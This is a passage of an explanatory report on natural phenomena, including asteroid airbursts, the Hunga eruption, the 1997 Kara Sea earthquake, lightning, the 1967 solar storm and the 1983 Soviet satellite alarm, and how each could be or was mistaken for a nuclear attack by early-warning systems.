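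Nobody saw the asteroid coming because it approached from near the Sun, where the sky is too bright for telescopes on the ground to search. In *Threats from space*, Remo and Haubold (2014) cite an estimate that more than 30 percent of the objects that come closer to Earth than a hundredth of its distance from the Sun arrive from that part of the sky. Like Worden, they worry that an explosion over a region in conflict might look like an act of war.

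Advance warning of small asteroids was rare. *Recent multi-kiloton impact events* (de la Fuente Marcos and de la Fuente Marcos, 2014) lists 33 explosions above about a kiloton from 2000 to 2013. Astronomers had spotted only one of the objects in advance, less than a day before it hit the atmosphere over Sudan in 2008. They have since predicted other impacts. In 2022, NASA calculated where the two-metre asteroid 2022 EB5 would hit, and US government sensors confirmed the time and place (NASA JPL, *US Space Force Releases Decades of Bolide Data to NASA*).

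At its peak, the Chelyabinsk fireball was about 30 times brighter than the Sun to someone directly below, and some people were sunburned. Nine days after the event, *A Preliminary Report on the Chelyabinsk Fireball/Airburst* (Brown, 2013) noted sightings from more than 700 kilometres away. The shock wave that followed raised air pressure in the city by only about 3 percent, but it blew out thousands of windows, and the flying glass was dangerous. More than 1,600 people were injured and over 7,000 buildings damaged, though nobody died.

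US government satellites timed the explosion's peak brightness to a tenth of a second, and their light measurements gave an energy of 530 kilotons. Infrasound gave 600 kilotons, seismic waves 430 and video recordings at least 470. Brown and colleagues used these figures to estimate an energy of about 500 kilotons, give or take 100. They also examined 42 infrasound stations in the network that monitors the nuclear test ban, and found that 20 had recorded the explosion clearly.

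The agreement between four methods shows how well scientists could measure the event afterwards, but not how quickly the Russian military identified it. Russia's emergencies ministry attributed the explosion to a meteor that day, but Vladimir Zhirinovsky, leader of the nationalist Liberal Democratic Party, told reporters that the Americans were testing a new weapon. No public account indicates that Russian forces treated the explosion as an attack. It happened in peacetime, and hundreds of cameras filmed the fireball and its trail.

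### How often asteroids explode with the energy of a weapon

The satellites that look for secret nuclear tests have also provided much of the evidence on asteroid explosions. Brown, Spalding, Worden and colleagues (2002), in *The flux of small near-Earth objects colliding with the Earth*, analysed nearly 300 flashes that American satellites had recorded in eight and a half years. According to SpaceRef's *How Often Do Large Asteroids Strike Earth?* (2002), they estimated that an explosion of at least 5 kilotons occurs about once a year and one of at least a megaton about once a century.

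The 2013 paper by Brown and colleagues extended the record to about 20 years and 58 explosions above a kiloton. They fitted this line to the data, where N is the number of explosions a year with an energy of at least E kilotons:

N = 3.31 × E^(−0.68)

The table shows the results of this formula. For comparison, it also shows results extrapolated from the 2002 estimate of one 5-kiloton explosion a year, using that paper's steeper slope of −0.90.

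| Energy of at least | 2002 estimate | 2013 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | About 4 a year | About 3 a year |
| 5 kilotons | About 1 a year | About 1 a year |
| 15 kilotons (Hiroshima) | Every 3 years | Every 2 years |
| 100 kilotons | Every 15 years | Every 7 years |
| 500 kilotons (Chelyabinsk) | Every 60 to 70 years | Every 20 years |
| 1,000 kilotons | About once a century | Every 33 years |

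The estimates agree for small explosions but diverge for large ones, where a single event can change the result. As a rough check, Chow and Brown's list contains five explosions of at least 30 kilotons in 30 years, while the 2013 formula predicts about ten and the 2002 estimate five or six. The satellites may have missed some. The list also excludes objects narrower than 7.5 metres, but at the density Chow and Brown assume, one of those would need to travel faster than about 27 kilometres a second to reach 30 kilotons, and the fastest object on the list reached 25 kilometres a second.

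Telescope surveys suggest that an object about ten metres wide should arrive every 20 to 40 years, but Chow and Brown's list of satellite detections implies one roughly every two years. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, converted four sets of atmospheric observations to a common size of more than ten metres. The resulting rates ranged from one impact every two years to one every 14 years, or 2 to 21 times the rates in their models. Comets may account for part of the gap, but its cause remains uncertain. The satellite counts matter more for false alarms than the telescope estimates do, because satellites record the flashes themselves.

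The counts may still be too low. *Observation of metre-scale impactors by the Desert Fireball Network* (2018) notes that US government reports rose from 19 fireballs a year to 26 or 27 after September 2002, which would suggest that coverage had become complete. Yet the public data do not include the asteroid 2014 AA, which exploded with an energy of about 0.4 kilotons. The satellites may have missed it, or the government may not have released the detection.

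Explosions of around a kiloton still occur near populated areas. On 30 May 2026, a fireball released about 1.1 kilotons over Cape Cod Bay, south-east of Boston, according to *Radar and Infrasound Observations of the 2026 May 30 Cape Cod Bay* (2026). Only three fireballs in the US government catalogue for 2025 were larger.

### How well satellites and software identify fireballs

Public information on automatic identification comes mainly from weather satellites. The Geostationary Lightning Mappers on American GOES satellites detect brief flashes, most of which are lightning. They also pick up fireballs too small for the government catalogue. In 2025, US government sensors had reported 20 fireballs by late June, while the lightning mappers had detected nearly 700, according to Eos' *Fireball Passes over Southeastern United States*.

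Smith and colleagues built software to find these fireballs among the lightning. Their first version applied a series of fixed tests and produced about 64,000 detections in just over a year, but fewer than 2 percent were confirmed fireballs. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It uses features such as the smoothness of the light curve, the straightness of the track and the distance from the point where sunlight would reflect off the Earth.

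| Measure | GOES-16 | GOES-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Detections that were confirmed fireballs (precision) | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| Confirmed fireballs that the software found (recall) | 74.0% | 72.4% |

More than half of the detections were unconfirmed, and the software missed about a quarter of the known fireballs. Lightning caused most of the false detections. Smith and colleagues consider their precision and recall figures lower limits, because people had not checked every new detection. That is reasonable for precision but less certain for recall, since a fireball nobody has found does not count as a miss.

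These error rates do not measure how often the software would mistake an asteroid for a nuclear explosion. Its training data contained fireballs, lightning and reflections, but no nuclear explosions. The software also relied on people to check its results against cloud images taken 5 to 15 minutes apart. Military systems have different sensors, and their error rates are not public.

Europe's newest lightning detector has similar difficulties. It records clear fireballs almost every day, according to ESA's *Fireballs and lightning, very, very frightening* (2026). But when people across central Europe saw a bright fireball on 8 March 2026, it registered only a faint signal in one pixel. The detector measures a narrow band of colour suited to lightning, so a fireball that looks bright from the ground can be faint in its data.

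Early measurements of a fireball can be wrong even when a satellite has detected it. The Debrief reported that NASA first put the energy of the Cape Cod Bay event at 300 tons of TNT and its height at about 64 kilometres, and that the satellite registered the flash as lightning. The later energy estimate was almost four times as high. Estimates of the height fell to 32 kilometres and then rose to 50, according to *A Study of the 30 May 2026 Meteor Event* (2026). That study used inexpensive infrasound sensors belonging to schools and hobbyists, which recorded a pulse with two peaks. The study had to consider whether the sound came from the explosion or from fragments hitting the sea.

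A fireball over the South Atlantic on 1 April 2026, which nobody mistook for a weapon, shows the value of independent satellites. US government sensors recorded an energy of 0.086 kilotons, a height of 90.5 kilometres and a speed so high that *A High-Likelihood Polar Interstellar Meteor Candidate* (2026) proposed an origin outside the solar system. *Multi-sensor Observations of a High-velocity Fireball over the South Atlantic* (Silber, Rubbrecht and colleagues, 2026) compared American and European lightning data and confirmed the location and direction, but found a speed about 18 percent lower. According to ESA's *Lightning watch satellites spotted mystery Atlantic fireball* (2026), the lower speed points to an origin in the outer solar system.

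Ground sensors can help where satellite coverage is poor, as it often is in the far north. The Alaskan fireball of 24 April 2025 came from a rock about 0.7 metres wide. Thompson (2026) recounts in *Scientists Heard the Fireball No Camera Could See* that Logan Scamfer noticed in earthquake data an N-shaped wave typical of a shock front. Scamfer and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories and elsewhere eventually found the event in records from 57 seismic and infrasound instruments. They combined these records with weather radar to reconstruct a path that differed from the one in video recordings by about two kilometres on average.

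This method could identify an asteroid after the event, but it would be slow for a decision about retaliation. The first ground signal arrived 155 seconds after the fireball appeared, and others kept arriving for half an hour. The researchers also picked out the signals by eye, in a region with an unusually dense network of instruments.

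## Could a volcano, an earthquake or lightning be mistaken for an attack?

A large volcanic eruption can release more energy than any nuclear weapon. It produces heat, a pressure wave, ground shocks and lightning, and it can cut communications. An earthquake shakes the ground much like an underground explosion, and lightning gives off a flash and a radio pulse. Instruments can distinguish all three from an attack, but sometimes only after hours or weeks.

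### The Hunga eruption of January 2022

Hunga is a mostly submerged volcano about 65 kilometres from the capital of Tonga, in the South Pacific. It exploded at about 04:15 UTC on 15 January 2022. Vergoz, Hupe and colleagues estimated the energy at 100 to 200 megatons of TNT in *IMS observations of infrasound and acoustic-gravity waves* (2022), compared with about 50 megatons for the largest nuclear test. All 53 working infrasound stations in the test-ban network recorded the explosion, the largest in the network's history.

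Other estimates are lower by up to a factor of 50. *The near-field tsunami generated by the 15 January 2022 eruption* cites figures of 4 to 18, about 10, and 9 to 37 megatons, while *Effects of the Hunga Tonga-Hunga Ha'apai Volcanic Eruption on Observations at Paranal* (2023) cites 61 megatons.

Formulas designed for bombs work badly on eruptions. Vergoz and colleagues reproduce one from 1971:

Y = 0.34 × P × T^(3/2) × √sin(r/R)

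Y is the energy in kilotons, P the pressure change in pascals, T the period of the wave in seconds, r the distance from the explosion and R the Earth's radius. Hunga's pressure wave was about as strong as that of the largest bomb test, but its period was roughly four times as long. At the same pressure and distance, the longer period multiplies the calculated energy by 4^(3/2), or eight. Matoza, Fee and colleagues (2022) found in *Atmospheric waves and global seismoacoustic observations of the January 2022 Hunga eruption* that such formulas gave impossibly large results. They think the eruption produced longer waves because it released its energy over many minutes. A program that assumed a nuclear explosion would therefore report a bomb larger than any ever built, which should make operators suspicious.

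The table compares the signs of an attack with those of an eruption.

| Signal | Nuclear attack | Eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Missile exhaust, which moves quickly | Hot gas and rock, which stay near the vent |
| Blast and infrasound | A sharp pulse from each explosion | Often longer and more complex; near Hunga, pressure rose for 7 to 10 minutes |
| Seismic waves | A short burst from each explosion near the ground | Overlapping waves; Hunga's had a magnitude of about 5.8 |
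| Flash and radio pulse | A double flash and a strong electromagnetic pulse | Many separate lightning flashes and radio pulses |
| Communications | May fail | May fail |
| Debris | Radioactive particles | Ash |

Missile-warning satellites look for hot water vapour and carbon dioxide. Volcanic gas contains a lot of both, so a satellite has to rely on movement to tell an eruption from a missile. Lightning could add to the confusion because optical and radio sensors can also detect it. The Hunga eruption produced almost 590,000 lightning strikes, according to *Solid Earth–atmosphere interaction forces during the 15 January 2022 Tonga eruption*.

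The loss of communications is more worrying. *The magmatic system under Hunga volcano* lists the destruction of undersea cables among the eruption's effects. In the invented asteroid scenario, the computer launched its missiles because an explosion and a communications failure happened to coincide. An eruption could cause both. The chance of meeting such a rule is:

P(both) = P(explosion signal) × P(lost contact, given that signal)

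The last term is small for an asteroid that leaves the lines intact, unless a crisis has already disrupted them. It could be large for an eruption near the capital, and in that case the second condition would add little protection.

Geography makes this unlikely, since no nuclear-armed state's capital is as close to an active volcano as Tonga's is to Hunga. Military bases can be closer. Russia keeps missile submarines in Kamchatka, within about 50 kilometres of active volcanoes, although those volcanoes are well known.

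### How to recognise an eruption, and when the clues fail

Most large eruptions come from known volcanoes and give some warning. At Hunga, a magnitude 4.0 seismic event on 18 December 2021 preceded more than two weeks of eruptions. Activity resumed on 13 January, with infrasound about ten times as strong as in December. The main eruption sent ash 58 kilometres high, and within two hours the cloud was 600 kilometres wide. The eruption lasted about 11 hours, according to *Far-reaching volcaniclastic density current deposits as evidence of explosive marine eruptions*.

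Several of these clues come too late for a state that plans to retaliate within half an hour. Hunga produced several large explosions in its first ten minutes, when nobody could have known that the eruption would last 11 hours. At an underground observatory in Japan, more than 8,000 kilometres away, magnetometers registered the eruption within moments and seismometers within minutes, but the pressure wave took about seven hours to arrive (*Response of the underground environment of the KAGRA observatory*, 2022). Checking for radioactive debris would take even longer. The test-ban organisation found no fallout from Hunga at any station (WABE, *Nuclear-test monitor calls Tonga volcano blast "biggest thing that we've ever seen"*).

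The remaining clues, location and earlier activity, help only if someone has been monitoring the volcano. Hunga's activity went mostly undetected before 2009, and scientists have far less information about most undersea eruptions than they had about this one. Even observers who are monitoring a volcano can be misled if it goes quiet, as Hunga briefly did before its main explosion.

A deep undersea eruption may never send ash or heat into the air. It would then look more like a secret underwater test than a missile attack, because only underwater and seismic sensors would detect it. A shallow eruption could cause an explosion in the air, which would be harder to interpret if no one knew the volcano was there. Most unknown volcanoes are in remote places that an attacker would have little reason to strike, which limits the danger.

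There is no publicly documented case of an eruption causing an attack warning. Published lists of false alarms, such as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, include a failed computer chip and the Soviet satellite error of 1983, but no volcano. Secret records might contain a case, but for now retaliation triggered by a volcano is hypothetical.

### Telling earthquakes from explosions

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions. This mainly produces P waves, which compress and stretch the ground along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger S waves, which move the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the two:

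P/S ratio = strength of P waves ÷ strength of S waves

A high ratio suggests an explosion. In small events, the difference between explosions and earthquakes is clearest at high frequencies, which fade with distance, so seismologists need a fairly close station. They also prefer to compare the event with known explosions and earthquakes from the same area.

A seismic event far deeper than anyone could drill must be natural, and a series of aftershocks points to an earthquake. Earthquakes also tend to produce stronger surface waves than explosions with equally strong P waves.

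### The Kara Sea event of August 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a magnitude 3.5 event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests less than a year before. CIA analysts first told senior officials that the event was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. Russia said it was an earthquake.

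The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) later confirmed that Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments at the test site that month. The most useful monitoring station, in northern Norway, was out of service for repairs. Early analysis could not rule out a location on land and found signals resembling those of an explosion.

The location soon weakened the case for a test. Richards and Kim (1997), two Columbia University seismologists, examined records from another station, in northern Finland, in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*. P waves travel faster than S waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. For the August event the gap was about eight seconds longer than for a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. Using typical speeds of 8.1 and 4.6 kilometres a second, the extra distance is:

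8 ÷ (1/4.6 − 1/8.1) ≈ 85 kilometres

Further analysis placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site, where the water is about 400 metres deep. Richards and Kim thought a secret test there was not credible without other evidence, such as a large drilling operation. They also found a low P/S ratio, noted an aftershock about four hours later, and concluded that the event was an earthquake.

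Norwegian and Russian seismologists were more cautious in NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), calling the P/S ratio inconclusive. They could not determine the event's depth or find the surface waves needed for another test. They found the smaller event that occurred four hours later, with a magnitude of 2.6, but no others in the following two weeks. They had no evidence of an explosion and thought the location suggested an earthquake, but did not reach a firm conclusion.

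In November, the CIA announced that an expert panel had found the event "almost certainly" unconnected to the test site and not nuclear. The panel could not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. Arms Control Today reported that the seismologist Lynn Sykes had by then said that experts in four countries strongly agreed that it was an earthquake. An earthquake is the better explanation, because the location and the later tremor both support it and nothing points specifically to an explosion.

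This was a suspected treaty violation, not a false warning of attack, and officials could take 11 weeks to investigate it. The quickest evidence was the location, which an automatic system estimated well about an hour after the event, long before experts had finished arguing over the seismic waves. But an hour is too long for launch on warning, and location would not have helped if the earthquake had struck under the test site, as another did under the American test site in Nevada that September.

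Small seismic events remain hard to identify. In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test near its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. CTBTO (2026), the test-ban organisation, said its network recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that it could not determine their cause from the data. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that NORSAR found strong P waves like those an explosion might produce, but cautioned that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test that day.

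Faster computers cannot make up for missing seismic stations. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sorts seismic signals from the Pacific Northwest into earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as landslides, and noise. It can scan a day of data from one instrument in nine seconds on ordinary hardware. A military version would still need good records from the region it monitored, including examples of the events it had to recognise.

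An earthquake is unlikely to be mistaken for a missile attack if the system must detect heat, a double flash or an electromagnetic pulse as well as ground shock. The risk would be higher if the system relied only on ground shock and lost contact, because a strong earthquake under a capital could cause both.

### Lightning

Lightning routinely causes false detections by satellites that look for nuclear explosions. FORTE, a small American satellite launched in 1997 to help detect secret nuclear tests, recorded more than two million lightning strikes, according to Scientific American's *Not Just Flash*. Its sensors measured light and radio waves. eoPortal's *FORTE (Fast On-Orbit Recording of Transient Events) / P94-1* identifies lightning as the main source of sudden radio pulses between 30 and 300 megahertz.

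An optical sensor that responds only to brightness can mistake a powerful lightning flash for a nuclear explosion. Science Frontiers' *Lightning Superbolts Detected By Satellites* (1977) reported that the Vela satellites recorded "superbolts" more than 100 times brighter than average lightning, at a rate of about five in every ten million flashes. But a superbolt lasts only about a thousandth of a second, and a nuclear flash has a second peak much later than that, so a sensor that checks for the second peak can reject the superbolt.

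Certain kinds of lightning can trigger radio detectors. *Detection of VHF lightning from GPS orbit* (2003) examined lightning that triggered a receiver on a GPS satellite. About 80 percent of the events were narrow bipolar events, which are very short, intense discharges inside clouds, and the other 20 percent were strong strokes between cloud and ground. Engineers can raise the threshold to exclude weaker pulses, but the strongest lightning will still trigger the receiver, so they also need to compare the shape and length of each pulse with those of a pulse from a nuclear explosion.

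One lightning strike can trigger both light and radio sensors, a common-cause error that a simple form of dual phenomenology would miss if it only required the two to agree. The combined data are still useful because they show how the two signals develop together. Clouds scatter the light from lightning and can disguise what kind of discharge produced it, so *FORTE Perspectives on the Physical Origins of Common Optical Lightning Phenomena* uses simultaneous radio measurements to identify the discharge. SENSER, an American experiment in detecting nuclear explosions, was designed to carry both kinds of sensor in a high orbit, according to *Using FORTE Data as a Proxy* (Peterson, Hamlin and Light, 2019).

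### Which trigger most resembles an attack?

The ranking below orders natural triggers by how many of six signs of an attack they reproduce: heat, a flash, a radio pulse, an air blast, a ground shock and lost communications. Rough matches count, and an asteroid is included for comparison.

| Trigger | Signs reproduced | Main difference from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | All six, with lightning supplying the flash and radio pulse | Fixed location, usually with earlier activity |
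| Asteroid | Four: heat, flash, air blast and ground shock | Moving source and no strong radio pulse |
| Earthquake | Two: ground shock and, if strong and nearby, lost communications | No missile heat or nuclear flash |
| Lightning | Two: flash and radio pulse | Too brief, with the wrong pattern of light |

A volcano produces the most signs of an attack, but an asteroid may be harder to identify in time. An asteroid's flash and blast are more like a bomb's, and it can arrive anywhere without warning.

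## Which natural events have been mistaken for an attack, or nearly so?

The three best-documented natural alarms involved the Moon or the Sun, not volcanoes or asteroids. A moonrise and sunlight on a cloud each affected one kind of sensor in a way its designers had not allowed for. In all three cases the equipment was new or recently upgraded. People have worried about asteroids causing false alarms more often than asteroids have caused them, and there is little evidence for the well-known stories about birds on radar.

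### The Moon over Thule, 5 October 1960

In 1960, the United States was building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of radar stations in Greenland, Alaska and England to detect Soviet missiles crossing the Arctic. The station near Thule Air Base in north-west Greenland opened first, at the start of October, and a few days later the Moon rose into its beams.

Thule's four fixed antennas sent out two fans of radio waves, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would estimate its path from the crossings. The rising Moon crossed the fans in the same order. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, gives the time between the Moon's two crossings as 20 minutes, whereas a missile would need only a minute or two.

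The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and General Electric had designed the radar to detect objects up to about 4,600 kilometres away. The computer probably matched the Moon's echo to the wrong pulse. A radar measures distance by timing the gap between a pulse and its echo. An echo from 4,600 kilometres takes 0.03 seconds to return, while one from the Moon takes 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the computer matches the echo to the latest pulse, it places the object within missile range.

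The system raised an alarm at level five, the highest at the time, in NORAD's operations centre in Colorado. A real attack should also have produced predictions of where the missiles would land. None appeared, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (Wainstein, 1975), a once-secret study, reports that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles, did the same. Neither history records how long this took, though the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the report as "quickly understood to be false". Engineers later added a filter that kept echoes from the Moon out of the computer.

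The evidence that this happened is strong, because both official histories give the same date, cause and response. However, Ray says the Moon crossed both fans, while Wainstein mentions only one. Ray's 20-minute interval between the crossings is also hard to explain. At Thule's latitude the Moon climbs at most about 3.5 degrees an hour, so it should have taken about an hour to get from the centre of one fan to the centre of the other. Broad beams would shorten the interval, but probably not to 20 minutes.

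Popular accounts of the alarm are more dramatic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* described "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers "poised on the runways". *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) states that the radar signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Ray and Wainstein mention neither the bombers nor that percentage in their accounts of the alarm. The percentage may describe what alarm level five meant, which Ray does not define. Ray does give a figure of 99 percent, but for the planned chance of detecting a real missile raid.

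The Air Force had expected natural false alarms. Its 1957 requirement for the system included rejecting those caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the Moon. The plans also included a second type of radar that would reduce false alarms by tracking individual objects. It was left out of the first phase at Thule because of budget limits, and construction of one began only in the month of the alarm.

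### The solar storm of 23 May 1967

Seven years later, the Sun disrupted the same radars. On 23 May 1967, a large group of sunspots produced three flares in less than two hours and a burst of radio waves. At 606 megahertz the burst reached 373,000 solar flux units, thousands of times the Sun's usual output at that frequency. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, call it the largest solar radio burst recorded in the twentieth century.

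The BMEWS radars operated at 440 megahertz. Nobody was measuring the Sun at exactly that frequency, but Knipp and colleagues consider it virtually certain that the burst was extremely strong at that frequency too. The Sun was low in the sky and visible from all three stations, and Thule's antennas were particularly well aligned with it. A radar receiver detects very faint echoes, so a strong source at the same frequency can drown them out.

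The radars therefore filled with noise that looked like deliberate jamming, not like missiles. An attacker might well begin by blinding the other side's radars, and American commanders regarded jamming on that scale as a potential act of war. It was more alarming because the Six-Day War in the Middle East was two weeks away. During the Second World War, supposed enemy jamming of radar had also turned out to be solar noise.

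Solar forecasters working for NORAD supplied the right explanation. The Air Force had set up their office in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and had since moved it into NORAD's mountain headquarters and staffed it around the clock. One forecaster, Arnold Snyder, recalled a colleague passing on a question from the command post about solar activity. In Space Daily's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war*, he remembers replying, "Yes, half the sun has blown away". The forecasters had measurements to support their explanation, because observatories in New Mexico and Massachusetts had watched the flares as they happened.

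The published accounts do not give the number of minutes commanders took to accept the explanation. Meanwhile, some bomber crews rushed to their aircraft, according to EARTH Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war*. Knipp and colleagues conclude that the bombers were in position to take off but stayed on the ground.

If the aircraft had taken off, the same flares that prompted the launch might have made it hard to call them back. X-rays from the flares had disturbed the upper atmosphere and disrupted high-frequency radio across the sunlit side of the Earth. Strategic Air Command relied mainly on that kind of radio to reach its aircraft, and it trained crews to complete their missions unless they received a clear recall order.

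The 1967 solar storm is a good example of a common-cause error. Under a rule that treated blinded radars and lost radio contact as independent signs of attack, the one storm would have counted twice.

Many observatories and several satellites recorded the solar storm, but the evidence for the military response is weaker. Air Force documents from the early 1980s, quoted in a 1995 presentation, mention a "near incident" without describing it. Knipp and colleagues' account of the suspected jamming relies on people who were present or who analysed the event afterwards, some of whom co-wrote the paper. Part of their evidence about the bombers comes from online tributes to Colonel C. K. Anderson, the forecasters' former commander, who died in 2015.

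The forecasters are therefore among the main sources for the claim that they succeeded. Their account is still plausible, because the Air Force greatly expanded its solar forecasting within two years and linked the expansion to the event in its documents. But the event is better described as a near-alarm than as a false warning of missiles, because there is no evidence that anyone reported a launch.

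A later solar flare did produce false targets. On 15 July 2002, after forecasters had warned a space operations unit about a flare and its radio bursts, a NORAD radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning it had registered several incoming objects that did not exist. Knipp and colleagues quote this entry from the Air Force weather service's history. The entry does not mention any alert, and the warning probably made the signals easier to dismiss.

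### The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union had designed its Oko ("Eye") satellites to avoid false alarms from sunlight. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth, from orbits that rose to 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. A rising missile would stand out against black space, and the long path through the atmosphere would absorb some of the sunlight reflected from the ground.

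This design failed shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, while it was still daytime in the United States. Geoffrey Forden explained for PBS that the Sun, a satellite and the missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the sensor. Clouds usually scatter light in all directions, but at the right angles they can reflect it in one direction, a little like a mirror. Arms Control Wonk (2008) notes that this is much harder for a satellite to filter out. The Soviet military had accepted the system for service only nine months earlier, and Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since then.

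The computer reported one missile launch, then several more a few minutes later, and classified them together as a missile attack. At the satellite command centre south of Moscow, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They could also see the satellite's images, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported to the next command post that the alarm was false.

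Petrov later gave several reasons for this judgement. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him even in such a tense year, and he expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles. The system was also new, and its operators knew that it produced false alarms. According to the AI Incident Database, Petrov also cited the lack of any sign of an attack on ground radars. That would have been weak evidence at first, because missiles launched from the United States take time to rise above a Soviet radar's horizon. Forden estimates that the incident lasted less than ten minutes.

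Petrov is usually credited with averting a nuclear war. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that Petrov's job was to alert his superiors, and that he may have saved the world by judging the alarm false. Forden, in an account for PBS, says Petrov refused to pass the alert on. Forden also argues that if the satellites had reported hundreds of missiles, the Soviet Union might have launched its own by mistake.

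Podvig disputes much of this. Since the computer's alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically, Petrov could not have kept it from them. His contribution was to tell them that it was wrong. Podvig thinks they would probably have reached that conclusion anyway, for three reasons:

- **Other people had to assess the alarm.** The early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff each had a command centre above Petrov's.
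- **False alarms were familiar.** They reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and operators knew that the system was unreliable.
- **A warning could not start a launch by itself.** At most, the leadership would have issued the preliminary command that made a launch possible, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

Podvig's case is stronger. He explains how the alarm travelled, and he answers Forden's point about hundreds of missiles, since even a large false attack would have produced no explosions. But he assumes that Soviet leaders would have followed their own procedure under pressure, and he cites no General Staff records of that night. Writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he called it "certain" that someone would have recognised the alarm as false, but by 2025 he thought it only "likely".

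Even the preliminary command would have carried some risk, because it would have authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if that post confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A false missile warning could therefore have removed a safeguard and made a second mistake more dangerous.

Petrov's decision was still admirable, because he had to contradict a computer whose designers were proud that it, and not a human, made the assessment. Podvig also points out that nobody knows, and Petrov did not know, what would have happened if he had stayed silent or confirmed the attack. The evidence supports the claim that he helped his superiors dismiss a serious false alarm, but not the claim that war would otherwise have followed.

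After the alarm, the Soviet military set up a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister. The commission reportedly found that the software mishandled difficult lighting, which helps to explain why Petrov's crew found no fault. The equipment was apparently working as designed, but its designers had not prepared the software for those conditions. Programmers then rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, according to the AI Incident Database, which names the satellite as Cosmos 1382.

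Podvig's source for the commission's finding is a 1993 article by the retired Soviet general Yuri Votintsev. The story became popular in the Western press that same year, according to PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020). Another semi-official Russian history mentions a "stern conversation" between the minister and the system's chief designer, but dates the incident to July 1983, which Podvig suspects is a mistake. The alarm and its cause are therefore well supported, though much of the detail comes from participants who described it a decade or more later.

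### Three fireballs: what sensors detected and what people feared

So far, asteroids have served better as warnings that one could be mistaken for an attack than as examples of that mistake. The table separates the warnings from the examples for the fireballs that writers on nuclear risk mention most often.

| Fireball | What happened | What people feared |
|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean, 6 June 2002 | US satellites recorded a flash with roughly the energy of the Hiroshima bomb | India or Pakistan might have mistaken a similar flash for a nuclear attack |
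| Near Thule, 25 July 2018 | US government sensors recorded a 2.1-kiloton explosion | The United States might have mistaken it for a Russian attack |
| Kyiv, 19 April 2023 | Cameras recorded a bright flash in the night sky | It might have been part of a Russian air attack |

The Mediterranean explosion caused no known alarm. In testimony published by the Acronym Institute, Worden said it had received little or no public notice. American satellites recorded about 30 such bursts a year, and this was among the largest they had recorded. The shock wave would have rattled a ship directly underneath and perhaps caused minor damage.

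Everything about India and Pakistan in this story is hypothetical, but the geography can be checked. The explosion was at about 34 degrees north and 21 degrees east, between Crete and Libya. Islamabad is at about 73 degrees east, and the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour:

(73 − 21) ÷ 15 ≈ 3.5 hours

If the asteroid had arrived three and a half hours earlier at the same latitude, it would have exploded close to Islamabad. A few minutes' difference would have put it over Kashmir, the region at the centre of the dispute. The "few hours" in Worden's warning is accurate for Pakistan, but Delhi, which Worden had also named, is about 600 kilometres south of that latitude.

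The rest of the warning, about inadequate sensors and panic, is harder to test. It was a senior officer's informed judgement and a good argument for sharing American data, but it was not evidence of how Indian or Pakistani commanders would have reacted.

The 2018 fireball attracted attention because it exploded near the base in north-west Greenland where the Moon had set off the alarm in 1960. It was about 43 kilometres up, according to the US government's fireball catalogue. Its energy of 2.1 kilotons and recorded speed of 24 kilometres a second imply that the object was only about two and a half metres across, if it was stony. Explosions of at least that energy happen about twice a year worldwide, according to the formula that Brown and colleagues fitted to satellite data.

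When the figures became public, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists said that the United States had evidently not mistaken the explosion for a Russian first strike. The explosion is well documented, but there is no public evidence that anyone at Thule or NORAD thought an attack was under way, so later retellings that describe it as a close call are speculative.

The Kyiv flash is a better test of how people react, because it appeared over the capital of a country at war with a nuclear-armed state. It lit up the sky at about ten in the evening, almost 14 months after Russia's full-scale invasion began. The city's military administration said an air-raid alert was in force but air defences were not firing, and attributed the flash to a falling NASA satellite called RHESSI. NASA replied that RHESSI was still in orbit. The satellite came down several hours later. Ukraine's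 space agency thought a meteor was the most likely cause but could not be certain.

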